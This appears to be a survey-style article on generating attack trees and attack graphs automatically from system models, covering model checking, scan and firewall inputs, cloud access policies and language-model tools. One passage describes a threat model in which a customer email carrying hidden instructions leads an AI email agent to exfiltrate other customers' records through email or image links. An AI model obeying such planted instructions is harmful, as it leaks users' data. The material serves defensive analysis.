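# Generating attack trees automatically from models of systems and infrastructure

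## Attack trees and what it means to generate one

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. The goal is the root, and branches split it into smaller and smaller subgoals, ending in actions that need no further explanation. Security analysts draw these trees to find out how many ways an attacker could reach something they want to protect, which way costs the attacker least, and how much a countermeasure would raise that cost. The best-known account is Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), which works through the ways to open a safe, but the idea is older. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2014) traces it to 1991, when Weiss adapted the fault tree, a diagram reliability engineers use to work out how failures of single parts can cause a whole system to fail.

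People still draw most attack trees by hand. Generating one means having a program compute it from a description of the system under attack.

### A small example

Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues (2023), in *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling*, use a tree for breaking into a server. In outline form it looks like this, with the type of each split in brackets:

- Gain unauthorised access to the server (SAND)
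  - Get a credential (OR)
    - Eavesdrop on a user (SAND)
      - Wait for the user to connect
      - Capture the user's credential
    - Brute-force the password
    - Use an exploit to create a new password
  - Log in remotely

The five lines with nothing beneath them are the leaves, or basic steps. Every other line is a goal with a refinement, meaning the set of subgoals that replaces it. Under an OR, the attacker needs only one of the subgoals, so they can eavesdrop, guess or exploit. Under a SAND (sequential AND), the attacker needs all the subgoals in the given order, since nobody can log in with a credential before getting it. Under a plain AND, the attacker also needs all the subgoals, but in any order. Schneier's attack tree for a safe uses an AND for overhearing the combination, because the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

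The distinction between AND and SAND matters when an analyst uses the tree to calculate, for example, the shortest time an attack could take. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Beyond 2014* that the times of a SAND's children add up, while an AND's children can run in parallel, so only the slowest counts. If waiting for the user takes eight hours and capturing the credential takes one, the SAND takes nine hours, whereas an AND would take eight. For cost, an OR takes the value of its cheapest child, and an AND takes the sum of its children's values.

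One reads off an attack by starting at the root, picking one child at each OR and keeping all the children at every other node. The server tree yields three attacks, all of which end with the remote log-in. The same three attacks would also fit into a plainer tree, with a single OR at the root and one branch for each complete attack. That tree is really just a list, with eleven nodes instead of eight and the log-in step included three times. Gadyatskaya and colleagues point out that the two trees have the same meaning, so producing some correct tree is trivial once the attacks are known. The hard parts are finding the attacks and arranging them so that a person can understand them.

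### Attack trees and attack graphs

A program that looks for attacks usually produces an attack graph before it produces a tree. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end in the intruder's success. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) defines it formally. Its model M consists of a set of states, a relation that specifies which state can follow which, and an initial state. L(M) is the set of all runs of the model, and P is the set of runs in which the attacker fails. The attack graph is L(M) minus P, which is the set of runs in which the attacker succeeds.

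Unlike a tree, a graph can have several paths into the same node, loops and more than one goal. In the server example, suppose an attacker, Eve, can learn the password of a legitimate user, Bob, by guessing it or overhearing it. If the graph's nodes are facts, both actions lead to the same node, "Eve knows Bob's password". If the nodes are complete states of the system, the actions lead to different nodes, because Bob is also logged in when Eve overhears the password. The extra states hardly matter with one server, but a model with thirty independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. This exponential growth, known as state explosion, is a standing problem for methods that search through states. Trees are easier to analyse by computer because, as Kordy and colleagues note, most calculations on a tree take time proportional to its number of nodes.

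The main reason to compute a graph first is that a program exploring a model moves from state to state, or from fact to fact, which produces a graph. Turning this into a tree requires choosing a goal for the root, which the graph does not need. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which defenders have noticed an intruder but do not know what the intruder is after. Its method works out where the intruder could have got to in the time elapsed, ranks the valuable targets within that range, and cuts the graph down to the paths that reach the top-ranked target in time. That target becomes the root, and the remaining graph is small enough to turn into a tree.

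### From system to tree in three steps

Gadyatskaya and colleagues describe a procedure that most of the formal methods share. Someone specifies the system, a program finds the attacks on it, and another program arranges those attacks into a tree.

For the server, the specification is short. Bob has a password that the server accepts, and Eve has one that it rejects. Four rules say what can happen:

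- A user who knows an accepted password can log in.
- An exploit makes the server accept Eve's password.
- Brute force reveals Bob's password to Eve.
- Eavesdropping reveals it too, provided that Bob has logged in.

The program then searches for attack traces, which are sequences of steps that lead from this starting point to a state in which Eve is logged in. The arranging step identifies the parts that the traces share. It must also find a label for each inner node, which is itself fairly difficult.

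Much of the existing work on checking software and hardware applies to the specification and the search. For example, a model checker is a program that explores the reachable states of a model to test whether some property always holds. It reports a violation as a sequence of steps, so if the property is "Eve never logs in", that sequence is an attack. The arranging step has no comparable body of work to draw on, and Gadyatskaya and colleagues call it largely an open problem. Some methods translate the system description directly into a tree, or fit ready-made pieces of tree to it, without separating specification, search and arrangement. This can be quicker, but it makes it harder to say what the tree should be faithful to.

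### Soundness and completeness

An attack tree is sound if every attack it shows is possible in the system model, and complete if it shows every attack possible in that model. Removing the exploit branch from the server tree leaves the tree sound but incomplete. Adding a branch in which Eve bribes an administrator makes the tree unsound, because no rule in the model allows bribery. This is true even if bribery would work on the real administrator, since soundness and completeness compare the tree only with the model.

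Sheyner and Wing say their attack graphs have both properties (they use "exhaustive" for complete) and are also succinct, containing only states and transitions that take part in some attack. Wideł and colleagues say that generators of this sort act as "push button" solutions, as long as a specification of the system is available and correct. That is a large condition, and a proof of completeness still leaves the analyst to check the model instead of the tree, which is progress only if the model is easier to check.

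Completeness also has to be defined carefully, even within the model. The rules for the server allow Bob to log in, Eve to guess his password, and Eve then to log in. This trace is valid, but Bob's log-in contributes nothing to the attack. A branch for every such trace would make the tree longer but no more informative. One remedy is to include only minimal attacks, meaning sets of steps that reach the goal but no longer do so if any step is removed. Even then, a complete tree for a real system may be too large to read.

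### Why not draw the tree by hand?

Schneier advises analysts to list the attacker's goals, think of all the attacks on each, repeat this down the tree, and hand the result to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. He admits that one may always forget an attack. Wideł and colleagues add that two experts who model the same system can produce trees that differ in size, structure and the attacks they contain. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002) puts the practical limit for building attack graphs by hand at about a hundred nodes. A shortage of people is another obstacle. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which organisations report that they skip this kind of analysis or keep it for their most critical systems.

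Analysts still draft attack trees by hand. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) proposes a method for assessing AI agents, meaning language models that can operate tools such as a mailbox or a command line. An analyst reads the system's documentation, code and configuration, then draws a data flow diagram showing its processes, data stores and trust boundaries. To build the tree, the analyst splits a harmful outcome into the objectives an attacker must achieve, chooses techniques for each objective from public threat catalogues, and looks for places in the diagram where each technique could work.

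In the case study, a developer lets the open-source assistant OpenClaw handle customer email. The root of one tree is a malicious customer obtaining other customers' records. To do this, the attacker must both manipulate the model through a message with hidden instructions and get the data out. The obvious defence is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access. According to the tree, this blocks only one route, since the agent can still send email or put the data into an image link that the chat program fetches automatically. The risk score stays at 9, in the highest band, with or without the sandbox. It drops to 3 only after the developer also restricts who can receive email and filters the links in outgoing messages.

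This useful finding came from somebody reading the architecture closely. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted. They argue that the layered structure makes gaps easy to locate, because a newly discovered technique belongs under particular objectives. That is true, but someone still has to notice the technique and search the diagram again. They also have to repeat this work every time the developer connects another tool, because a hand-drawn tree starts to become outdated as soon as the system changes.

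### What a survey of the field found

Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023) collected methods for generating attack trees and graphs in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*. They searched titles, kept five relevant papers, and followed references and citations from those until they had 20. They sort the methods by where the information in the tree or graph comes from. Model-driven methods use fixed rules to translate a description of the system directly into a tree or graph. Analysis-driven methods, including those that use model checkers, search or otherwise analyse the description and build the tree or graph from what they find. Vulnerability-driven methods start with known weaknesses or ready-made fragments and match them to the system.

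Konsta and colleagues list nineteen approaches in their tables: two model-driven, eight analysis-driven and nine vulnerability-driven. Ten produce graphs and the other nine produce trees. They acknowledge that the classes overlap, since a model checker may also use a public database of vulnerabilities. Konsta, Lafuente and colleagues (2024) published a journal version in *Survey*, which later received a corrigendum. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) still uses the same three classes.

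Konsta and colleagues report considerable gaps. Nine of the nineteen approaches come with formal proofs and two with open-source code. None has a reproducibility badge, which some publishers give to experiments that others can rerun, but several of the papers predate these badges. Few of the tree generators use SAND. Konsta and colleagues found only one method that goes some way towards updating its result when the system changes, and it dates from 1998. They also note that the configuration files a generator needs would be valuable to an attacker, so collecting them creates a risk.

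Their most general complaint is that generated models may mean little to the people who use them, who then have to refine the output by hand. Model-driven methods in particular start from something already close to a threat model, which defeats part of the purpose of automatic generation.

Someone choosing a method will probably care more about what the result guarantees than about where the information comes from. The table below sorts the main families by guarantee and adds language models, which the survey did not cover.

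| Method family | Input | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Formal model of system and attacker, plus a property the attacker wants to break | Sound and complete for the model | State explosion |
| Reachability rules | Network and machine configurations, expressed as logical facts | Every attack follows from the facts and rules | Blind to attacks that no rule describes |
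| Process descriptions and models of organisations | Communicating processes, or a map of places, people and access policies | All attacks in the model, for the process-based method; no proof for the maps | Someone has to write a detailed model first |
| Factoring a list of attacks | Attacks and the goals they achieve, taken from a system model | Sound, with correct labels | Gadyatskaya and colleagues tried it only on a small example |
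| Templates and attack libraries | Network map, event log or draft tree, plus a library of patterns | Varies; no better than the library | Generic trees, and a library that needs constant updating |
| Language models | Source code repository | No formal soundness, as Leo and colleagues state of their own system | Experts have to review the output |

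## Building the system model from scans, configurations and code

A generator can only find attacks that follow from the facts it receives. For a computer network, Sheyner and Wing list nine kinds of fact. Three describe the network as a whole: which machines (hosts) are on it, which of them can connect to which, and which accept log-ins from another host without authentication. Five describe each host: its name and address, its operating system, the services it runs, its known vulnerabilities, and its users' settings, such as whether the email program runs scripts. The ninth is a rule for each vulnerability, stating what an attacker needs to exploit it and what they gain.

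Sheyner and Wing thought it unrealistic to collect the system data by hand for more than a few hosts, so they connected their program to three existing tools. Nessus, which scans machines over the network, found only part of what an attacker could use. MITRE's Outpost collected detailed settings from each host but nothing about how the hosts connect. Lockheed Martin's ANGI supplied the connections, but someone still had to write the attack rules.

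A model of a present-day system can draw on more sources, and each misses different things. In the table, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and a store is a place in the cloud that holds files.

| Source | Example of a fact it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Host H runs a web server with a known flaw | Unmanaged machines that nobody scans, and flaws the scanner has no test for |
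| Firewall rules | H can connect to database D | Routes around the firewall, such as a laptop with its own mobile connection |
| Identity and access policies | Role R may read store S | Who can really use R, for example when colleagues share a password |
| Infrastructure as code | Machine M runs with role R | Anything that someone created or changed by hand |
| Container-cluster settings | Container C can read the cluster's stored passwords | Flaws and passwords inside the container's own software |
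| Architecture documents | Training jobs write to S through gateway G | Changes since someone drew the diagram |

Scans, configurations and code will not show that a manager has told a contractor to use a colleague's account. An analyst has to find out about such verbal approvals by asking people, then add them to the model by hand.

### NetSPA

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built NetSPA (Network Security Planning Architecture) to compute attack graphs for whole company networks. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, report that administrators would not let them even test the tool unless it needed very little typing and finished within minutes on ordinary hardware. It also had to run on site, preferably on a computer with no network connection, because an attack graph would show an intruder how to break in.

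NetSPA requires four inputs and imports three of them automatically: a vulnerability scan of each subnet (a group of machines with no filtering between them), public databases that describe the vulnerabilities, and the firewalls' configuration files. The administrator only has to enter the fourth, which is how gateways connect the subnets. The firewall files are essential because a firewall may accept connections from just one address, and a scanner at any other address will miss that opening. Administrators can also list the machines they use to manage others. NetSPA then assumes that an attacker who takes over one of these machines also gets every host that the machine can manage through an open port.

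Lippmann and colleagues expected the public databases to give exact conditions for exploiting each vulnerability, but found them incomplete and inconsistent. They therefore assumed the worst case, that an attacker will exploit any vulnerability they can reach over the network, however difficult that may be. For each vulnerability, NetSPA records only whether an attacker can exploit it from another machine, and whether doing so gives them user access, administrator access, the ability to disable a service, or something else. An expert can classify 90 to 100 vulnerabilities a day this way. For larger numbers, the team trained a statistical classifier on 215 examples. It was right nearly every time about whether an attacker could exploit a vulnerability from another machine, and more than 90% of the time about what the attacker would gain.

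NetSPA treats firewalls just as pessimistically. If a rule opens a port only at certain hours, NetSPA counts the port as always open, and by default it assumes an outside attacker can fake any source address. These assumptions make the graph err towards showing too many attacks, which is safer than showing too few, but they don't compensate for vulnerabilities missing from the scan.

Determining reachability, or which machines can connect to which ports, often takes the most computation. The obvious method is to build a table with a row for each source machine and a column for each open port. With H machines and P open ports on each, the table has H × H × P entries, or 20 million for 1,000 machines with 20 open ports each. Filling in each entry may require checking every firewall rule.

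NetSPA avoids most of this work by grouping machines. If nothing filters traffic within a subnet, all its machines can reach the same ports there, so they can share one row. Machines that every firewall rule treats alike can also share a row for ports outside the subnet. For two subnets of 200 machines each, with one open port per machine, the full table has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Grouping can reduce this to four rows of 200 entries, or 800 in total, with one row for traffic inside each subnet and one for each direction between them. NetSPA also leaves out rows for machines that the attacker never reaches.

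Lippmann and colleagues tried NetSPA on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, one at a military site and two at their own laboratory. Each analysis took a few minutes. The scans typically reported vulnerabilities on hundreds of computers, which NetSPA usually narrowed down to fewer than ten "stepping-stone" hosts through which an outsider could get in. People who examined those hosts by hand found incorrect firewall rules, unpatched servers, and some false alarms from the scanner. These results are good evidence that the tool saves administrators work, but weaker evidence that the graphs were complete, since nobody attacked the networks to look for routes that NetSPA had missed.

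For larger networks, the team used simulations on a single desktop computer:

| Simulated hosts | Firewall rules naming specific addresses | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 50 | 71 seconds |
| About 20,000 | 50 | 29 minutes |
| About 40,000 | 50 | 96 minutes |
| About 10,000, with more open ports | 2,000 | 2.9 hours |

In the last run, computing reachability took 96% of the time. The number of rules can matter more than the number of machines. On a network of only 517 hosts, increasing the rules from 100 to 2,000 raised the time from 10 seconds to 90 minutes. Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) later described a prototype that used a more compact type of graph and processed simulated networks of over 50,000 hosts in less than four minutes.

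The graph can also grow too large. If an attacker can get past a firewall through any of six machines, and past the next barrier through any of six more, the graph repeats everything beyond them 36 times. This repetition produced 18,403 nodes for a simulated network of 1,027 hosts. Merging machines that the attacker can compromise from exactly the same places reduced the graph to five nodes, but it then no longer showed which machine in a group makes the next step possible.

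### How much a bad scan matters

Lippmann and colleagues checked their scanner on two machines and concluded that it detected remotely exploitable vulnerabilities accurately, apart from false alarms. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) got much less encouraging results from a larger test, reported in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They set up 199 machines for eight fictitious organisations, scanned them with the commercial scanner Nexpose, and gave the scan results to MulVAL, a tool that derives attack graphs from logical rules. Two teams of Swedish government security specialists then attacked the networks for two days.

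MulVAL had predicted that attackers could gain full control of 80 machines and that the other 119 were safe. The teams took over 6 of the 80 and 34 of the 119, so their success rate was more than three times as high against the machines predicted to be safe.

The 74 machines that MulVAL predicted would be taken over but weren't are weak evidence of error, since the attackers may have run out of time or preferred other targets. The 34 takeovers it failed to predict are stronger evidence. In every case the attackers used a vulnerability that Nexpose had missed, and a single missed Windows flaw gave them 24 machines. Sommestad and Sandström added the missing vulnerabilities by hand, but MulVAL still ruled out full control of 27 of the 34 machines, because it assumed that any remote exploit yields only limited access. After they corrected that assumption, it predicted all 40 takeovers. Assuming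 the worst about what each exploit yields would have prevented the error about access, but MulVAL would still have lacked the vulnerabilities that Nexpose missed.

The machines in this test were unusually out of date, so the percentages may not apply to a well-run company. But old, well-known flaws should be the easiest for a scanner to find.

### Cloud permissions as logic

An attacker who steals the right credentials for a cloud account may not need a software flaw, because the role those credentials belong to already has permission to read the data. The relevant facts are therefore in the access policies, which programs can analyse much more exactly than they can scan a machine.

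A request specifies who wants to do what to which resource, along with circumstances such as the sender's network address. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a policy contains statements that allow or deny requests, and a denial always wins. In simplified form, a request r succeeds if

allowed(r) = (A₁(r) or A₂(r) or …) and not (D₁(r) or D₂(r) or …)

where each A is the condition in an "allow" statement and each D the condition in a "deny" statement.

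Suppose an analyst wants to know whether anyone outside the training team can read store S, which holds model weights. They add three conditions to the formula: the requester is not in the team, the action is "read", and the resource is in S. They then run an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the solver finds a request from role R, the system model gains the fact "role R may read store S". If it proves that no such request exists, the policy blocks that route. Testing requests one at a time could never prove this, because wildcards in a policy can match infinitely many names. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) uses this kind of translation to check a possibly infinite number of requests.

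AWS's internal service Zelkova checks policies by automated reasoning. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) describes it and notes that researchers have studied Microsoft's Azure much less. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (2023) represents Google Cloud's policies as a system that moves between states and checks properties that the user defines.

A proof about one policy does not show who can assume the role. Role Q might have no direct access to S but still reach it by switching to R. *SkyEye* (2025) criticises Cloudsplaining, a popular checker, because it flags dangerous combinations of permissions but does not follow chains of roles. Following these chains requires rules that combine facts from many policies.

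### Infrastructure as code and container clusters

Infrastructure as code puts many of these facts in one place. A single set of files may declare a machine, the role it runs with, the store it uses and the firewall rules between them. A generator can read the files before anything is built, so an engineer could spot a new attack path while reviewing a change. But the files often contain variables, such as the range of addresses that may connect, whose values come from elsewhere at deployment. A generator that reads only the files has to guess these values or assume the least secure ones. Some deployment tools can print a plan of what they will build, which is a better input because many of the values are filled in.

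Container clusters add another layer of permissions. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Its settings determine which containers can read stored passwords, which can connect to each other, and which can access the files of the machine they run on. An attacker who controls a container with access to the machine's files may be able to take over the machine and every other container on it. Containers can also take on cloud roles, so a model that covers only the cluster, or only the cloud account, will miss attacks that cross from one to the other.

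### Reconstructing a missing architecture

Factories, power stations and heating networks run for decades on equipment from many suppliers, and their documentation is often out of date or lost, so sometimes there are no files to build a model from. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, a tool that uses language models to rebuild a description of such a system from whatever information remains.

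ASTRAL is meant to accept diagrams, configuration files and inventories, but the prototype takes only images and context that the user types in. A language model first turns the diagram into structured text that lists components, data flows, entry points and trust boundaries (the places where data passes between zones with different levels of trust). Rules based on industrial standards restrict its output. For example, a field sensor should communicate through industrial protocols rather than the web's HTTP. Further prompts produce a list of threats, an attack tree, and a probabilistic model that estimates risk. The threat prompt also includes an instruction to list missing information, which the user can supply for another round.

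ASTRAL's main example is FrostyGoop, malware that cut off the heating in over 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. Public reports of the attack leave out most of the firewall rules, software versions and internal network structure. Given a partial diagram, ASTRAL produced seven new attack paths and log-in flows across five trust boundaries. However, the published prompt for the first step includes an instruction not to infer anything that is not visible in the diagram, so it is hard to tell whether the added details came from the diagram, the user, or the model's general knowledge of such plants. Details from general knowledge would describe a typical heating system, which may differ from the one attacked.

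Huang and colleagues tested the design on three systems, running each variant ten times. Without the diagram, the average number of valid trust boundaries fell from 5.1 to 3.9 for the heating system and from 6.5 to 3.7 for a solar installation. Without the restricting rules, the model produced no usable attack model, and when the rules were applied, no attack path broke the known divisions of the network. The counts depended heavily on the settings that control the model's randomness. For a medical system, the same diagram gave an average of 4.8 boundaries under the standard settings and 8.6 under different ones. Because there was no correct answer to compare the results with, a higher count could mean that the model found more real boundaries or that it invented some.

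Fourteen security practitioners from the first author's professional network also tried the tool. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 4.64 for usefulness and 4.00 for trustworthiness, its lowest rating. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured these perceptions instead of the accuracy of the reconstruction. Until someone compares ASTRAL's output with a fully documented plant, its users should check each reconstructed fact with whoever runs the system.

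### Declared and observed state

A system's declared state is what its files and documents specify, and its observed state is what someone finds by examining it while it runs. NetSPA uses both, taking firewall rules from files and vulnerabilities from scans.

Suppose the files allow only role R to read the store S. During an outage, an engineer also gives role Q access through the cloud provider's website. A colleague approves the change over the phone, and nobody reverses it afterwards. A tree generated from the files can still be provably sound and complete for the declared state, but it has no branch for an attacker who steals Q's credentials to read S, because the model no longer matches the system.

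A model can also include components that no longer exist, which makes the tree show attacks that cannot happen. If the files still declare a gateway that someone has deleted, every branch that goes through it is impossible. Declared defences that are not in force have the opposite effect and hide real attacks. In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator can declare a rule that blocks connections between two containers, but the rule has no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces it. If it doesn't, a generator that reads only the declaration will leave out attacks that use those connections.

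Observation can also leave parts of a system out of the model. A scan covers only machines that are switched on and reachable at the time. Activity logs show which permissions people and programs have used, but an attacker who steals a role can use any permission it holds. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions that developers gave to cloud applications with those the applications need, and finds that 18.8% of the applications have unnecessary permissions that an attacker could use to gain further privileges. A model based on normal activity would omit these permissions.

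Both kinds of fact are therefore worth collecting and comparing. Where they disagree, someone has made an undocumented change, a control is not working, or the observer has missed something, and each of these is worth investigating before generating a tree. Storing the source and date of every fact lets an analyst who doubts a branch see whether it depends on this morning's permissions or on a three-year-old diagram, and decide which facts to refresh first.

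## Finding every attack with a model checker

A model checker can exhaustively search a model of a system for attacks. Researchers developed model checking in the 1980s to find design errors in circuits and communication protocols. It requires a finite set of states, a set of transitions between them, and a property that the system should always have.

In an attack model, a state is a complete description of the system at one moment, including who has what access to which machine. A transition is usually a single action by the attacker. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The property is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Model checkers write it as

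AG(¬unsafe)

where ¬ means "not" and AG means "in every state of every possible run". If "unsafe" stands for "Eve is logged in", this is the property "Eve never logs in" from the server example.

An ordinary model checker reports just one violation, which suits an engineer who will fix the fault and run the check again. But as Sheyner (2004) points out in *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs*, network administrators cannot fix every weakness, so they need to see all the attacks before deciding which ones to prevent. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues had therefore modified a model checker called NuSMV to produce all the attacks at once. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints their 2002 paper with its proofs.

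### Two hosts and four attacks

The paper's example is a network with two target hosts behind a firewall that lets all traffic through. An intrusion detector monitors traffic between the outside world and each host, but not traffic between the two hosts. The intruder wants full administrative control of host 2, which runs a database, and has four kinds of attack available:

| Attack | What the intruder needs | Effect | Does it set off the alarm on a monitored route? |
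|---|---|---|---|
| Remote overflow: send a log-in service more data than it can handle | A connection to a host with the flawed service (host 1) | Full control of that host | One version does, another does not |
| Plant a trust file through the file-transfer service | A connection to a host with badly configured file transfer | The host accepts log-ins from the intruder's current machine without a password | No |
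| Remote log-in | A host that trusts the intruder's current machine | Ordinary user access | Yes |
| Local overflow: exploit a flawed program on the host itself | Ordinary user access | Full control of that host | No |

A state of this model records the intruder's level of access to each host (none, user or full control), which hosts trust each other, which services are running, and whether the alarm has gone off. A state is unsafe if the intruder fully controls host 2 and the alarm has not gone off.

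### Working back from the goal

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find every state that is reachable from the starting state.
2. Among these, find every state from which an unsafe state is still reachable. To do this, start with the unsafe states, add every state that has a transition into the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. Keep the transitions that both begin and end in this set, and discard the rest.

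In the example, step 2 starts from full control of host 2 with no alarm. One action earlier, the intruder had user access to host 2 and could use the local overflow. Before that, the intruder controlled host 1, and host 2 trusted host 1, so the intruder could log in over the unmonitored link. Earlier still, the intruder took over host 1 with the stealthy version of the remote overflow, then planted the trust file from there. This reaches the starting state, so the four actions form an attack.

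The intruder could also plant a trust file on host 2 from outside and log in directly, but that log-in would set off the alarm. Nothing in the model can undo an alarm, so no unsafe state is reachable afterwards, and the algorithm drops every state in which the alarm has gone off.

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues prove that a run of the model violates the safety property if and only if it is an attack in the graph, which makes the graph complete and sound. They also prove that every state and every transition in the graph belongs to at least one attack.

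The proof follows from how the algorithm builds the set. If a run ends in an unsafe state, every state along it is reachable and can lead to an unsafe state, so step 2 keeps them all. Step 3 then keeps every transition of the run, because both ends of each are in the set. Conversely, every attack in the graph is a real run, because the algorithm adds no states or transitions to those in the model. For the other two parts, any state s in the graph has a path to it from the start and a path from it to an unsafe state, and joining the two gives an attack that contains s. Similarly, for a transition from s₁ to s₂, joining a path from the start to s₁, the transition itself, and a path from s₂ to an unsafe state gives an attack that contains the transition.

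The lemma does not rule out attacks with pointless steps. Sheyner and Wing's later toolkit reduces these by adding a precondition to each action that disables it once the intruder has achieved the action's main purpose another way. For example, an intruder who already controls a web server cannot attack it again. They acknowledge that this could hide attacks that rely on an action's side effect, such as shutting down a service. The graph is still complete for the model, but the model now allows fewer attacks.

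### What the graph showed

NuSMV took about five seconds to produce the graph for the two-host network. To find out which attacks the intruder needed, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues changed the model so that each run begins by choosing which of the four attacks are available. They also included attacks that set off the alarm. The intruder could succeed with all four attacks, or with all except the remote overflow, though without the overflow the alarm always went off. Preventing any one of the other three attacks would therefore protect host 2 completely.

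They also used the graph to compare defences. They assumed that a detector, where present, notices the remote overflow with probability 0.8, the planting of a trust file with 0.5, the remote log-in with 0.95 and the local overflow with 0.2. The intruder's best plan is to take over host 1, with a 0.2 chance of avoiding detection, and then attack host 2 over the unmonitored link. If the defender monitors that link too, the intruder's best plan is to attack host 2 directly from outside, and the chance of avoiding detection falls to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the defender instead puts a detector on host 2 that can notice the local overflow, the chance falls only to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The detection rates were arbitrary, so these results illustrate the method and are not evidence about real detectors.

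For a larger test, the team added two hosts, four attacks, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. The resulting graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to construct. Model checking took five minutes of that time, and the team's procedure for generating the graph, which they had not yet optimised, took the rest.

### State explosion

A model with n yes-or-no variables has up to 2ⁿ states, so each extra variable can double the number. In the two experiments, however, the intruder could reach only a tiny fraction of the possible states:

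| Model | Yes-or-no variables | Possible states | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two target hosts | 91 | About 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 101 |
| Larger network | 229 | About 8.6 × 10⁶⁸ | 6,190 |

The number of reachable states can also grow exponentially with the number of hosts. If an intruder can compromise any of 20 hosts independently, every combination of compromised hosts is a reachable state, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and each additional host of this kind doubles the total.

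NuSMV uses binary decision diagrams to avoid listing states one by one. Each diagram represents a set of states as a series of yes-or-no questions about the variables, asked in a fixed order, with each path ending in "in the set" or "not in the set". It merges identical parts and skips questions that make no difference. With 30 variables, for example, the set of states in which the first variable is true has over 500 million members, but its diagram needs only one question. NuSMV can combine sets, or find all the states one step before a set, by working directly on the diagrams.

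How much space this saves depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a set contains the states in which each of ten hosts has an open port exactly when it runs a web server. If both questions about one host come before those about the next, the diagram needs 30 questions in total. If all ten port questions come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of answers to them, and the total rises to 3,069.

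Decision diagrams have allowed engineers to check circuits with more than 10¹²⁰ states, because circuits have a regular structure. The diagrams worked much less well for attack graphs. Sheyner reports that NuSMV at first could not process a model with only 600 reachable states, and still took over two hours after the team found a suitable order for the variables. The program could take hours to build a diagram of all the transitions, even when the intruder could reach very few states.

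Sheyner therefore switched to explicit-state search, which starts from the initial state and visits the reachable states one by one. In 108 tests, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transitions. The largest graph, with 46,000 states and 838,000 edges, took 38 seconds. It had about twelve times as many edges as the graph in the two-hour experiment, although the models were different. Wing (2003) cautions in *Scenario Graphs Applied to Security* that the comparison is not definitive, since the team did not fine-tune the version based on decision diagrams.

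An explicit search also has to store every state it has visited, so it can run out of memory. Storing an eight-byte fingerprint in place of each full state saves memory, but two states can have the same fingerprint. The search may then skip a new state and everything beyond it, or connect the graph to the wrong state, so the result may be neither complete nor sound. Sheyner's alternative uses 14 bytes per state to record which state came before it and which action led to it. The program can then reconstruct any state when fingerprints match, which keeps the result complete and sound but makes the search slower.

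### Asking for one attack at a time

It is also possible to find all the attacks with a model checker that reports only one violation per run. Al Ghazo, Ibrahim and colleagues (2020), in *A2G2V*, do this by running the checker repeatedly. The user describes the system in AADL, a language in which engineers specify components and how they connect, and adds the vulnerabilities, the preconditions and effects of each attack, and the security property. A model checker called JKind then looks for an attack. When it finds one, A2G2V adds that attack to the property as a permitted exception and runs the search again. After a few rounds the property is

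Φ or CE₁ or CE₂ or CE₃ …

where Φ is the original property and each CE (counterexample) is an attack that the tool has already found. Only a new attack can violate this longer property. Each search covers attacks up to a certain length, which the tool adjusts as it goes. According to a poster on the tool by Al Ghazo and Kumar, it stops once it has found every attack that never returns to an earlier state.

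This approach uses existing model checkers, but it needs a separate search for each attack. If an attack consists of ten steps that can happen in any order, a graph can represent it with 1,024 states and 5,120 transitions. A2G2V would have to find and exclude all 3,628,800 possible orders one at a time.

*Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks* (Al Ghazo and Kumar, 2023) reports results for a water-treatment testbed with 12 devices and 23 connections. The attacker starts at a remote station and tries to gain full control of the control-room computer, the operator's screen or one of the controllers that run the physical process. A2G2V found 150 attack sequences. A second program then looked for a small set of attacker actions that, if blocked, would stop all 150 sequences. In 15 seconds, it found that blocking three of the 96 possible combinations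 of attack and device was enough. An exact method also found a set of three but took 18 minutes, while an earlier approximate method took 16 seconds and found a set of four.

The published rules for the testbed also show how a small mistake in a model could hide attacks. Each rule removes the vulnerability that the attacker has just used, but does not specify the host. Taken literally, breaking into one of the six controllers would repair the same flaw in the other five. The tool may well keep the hosts separate, since the text defines vulnerabilities host by host, but a model checker would accept either version.

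### Defenders, lost access and broken services

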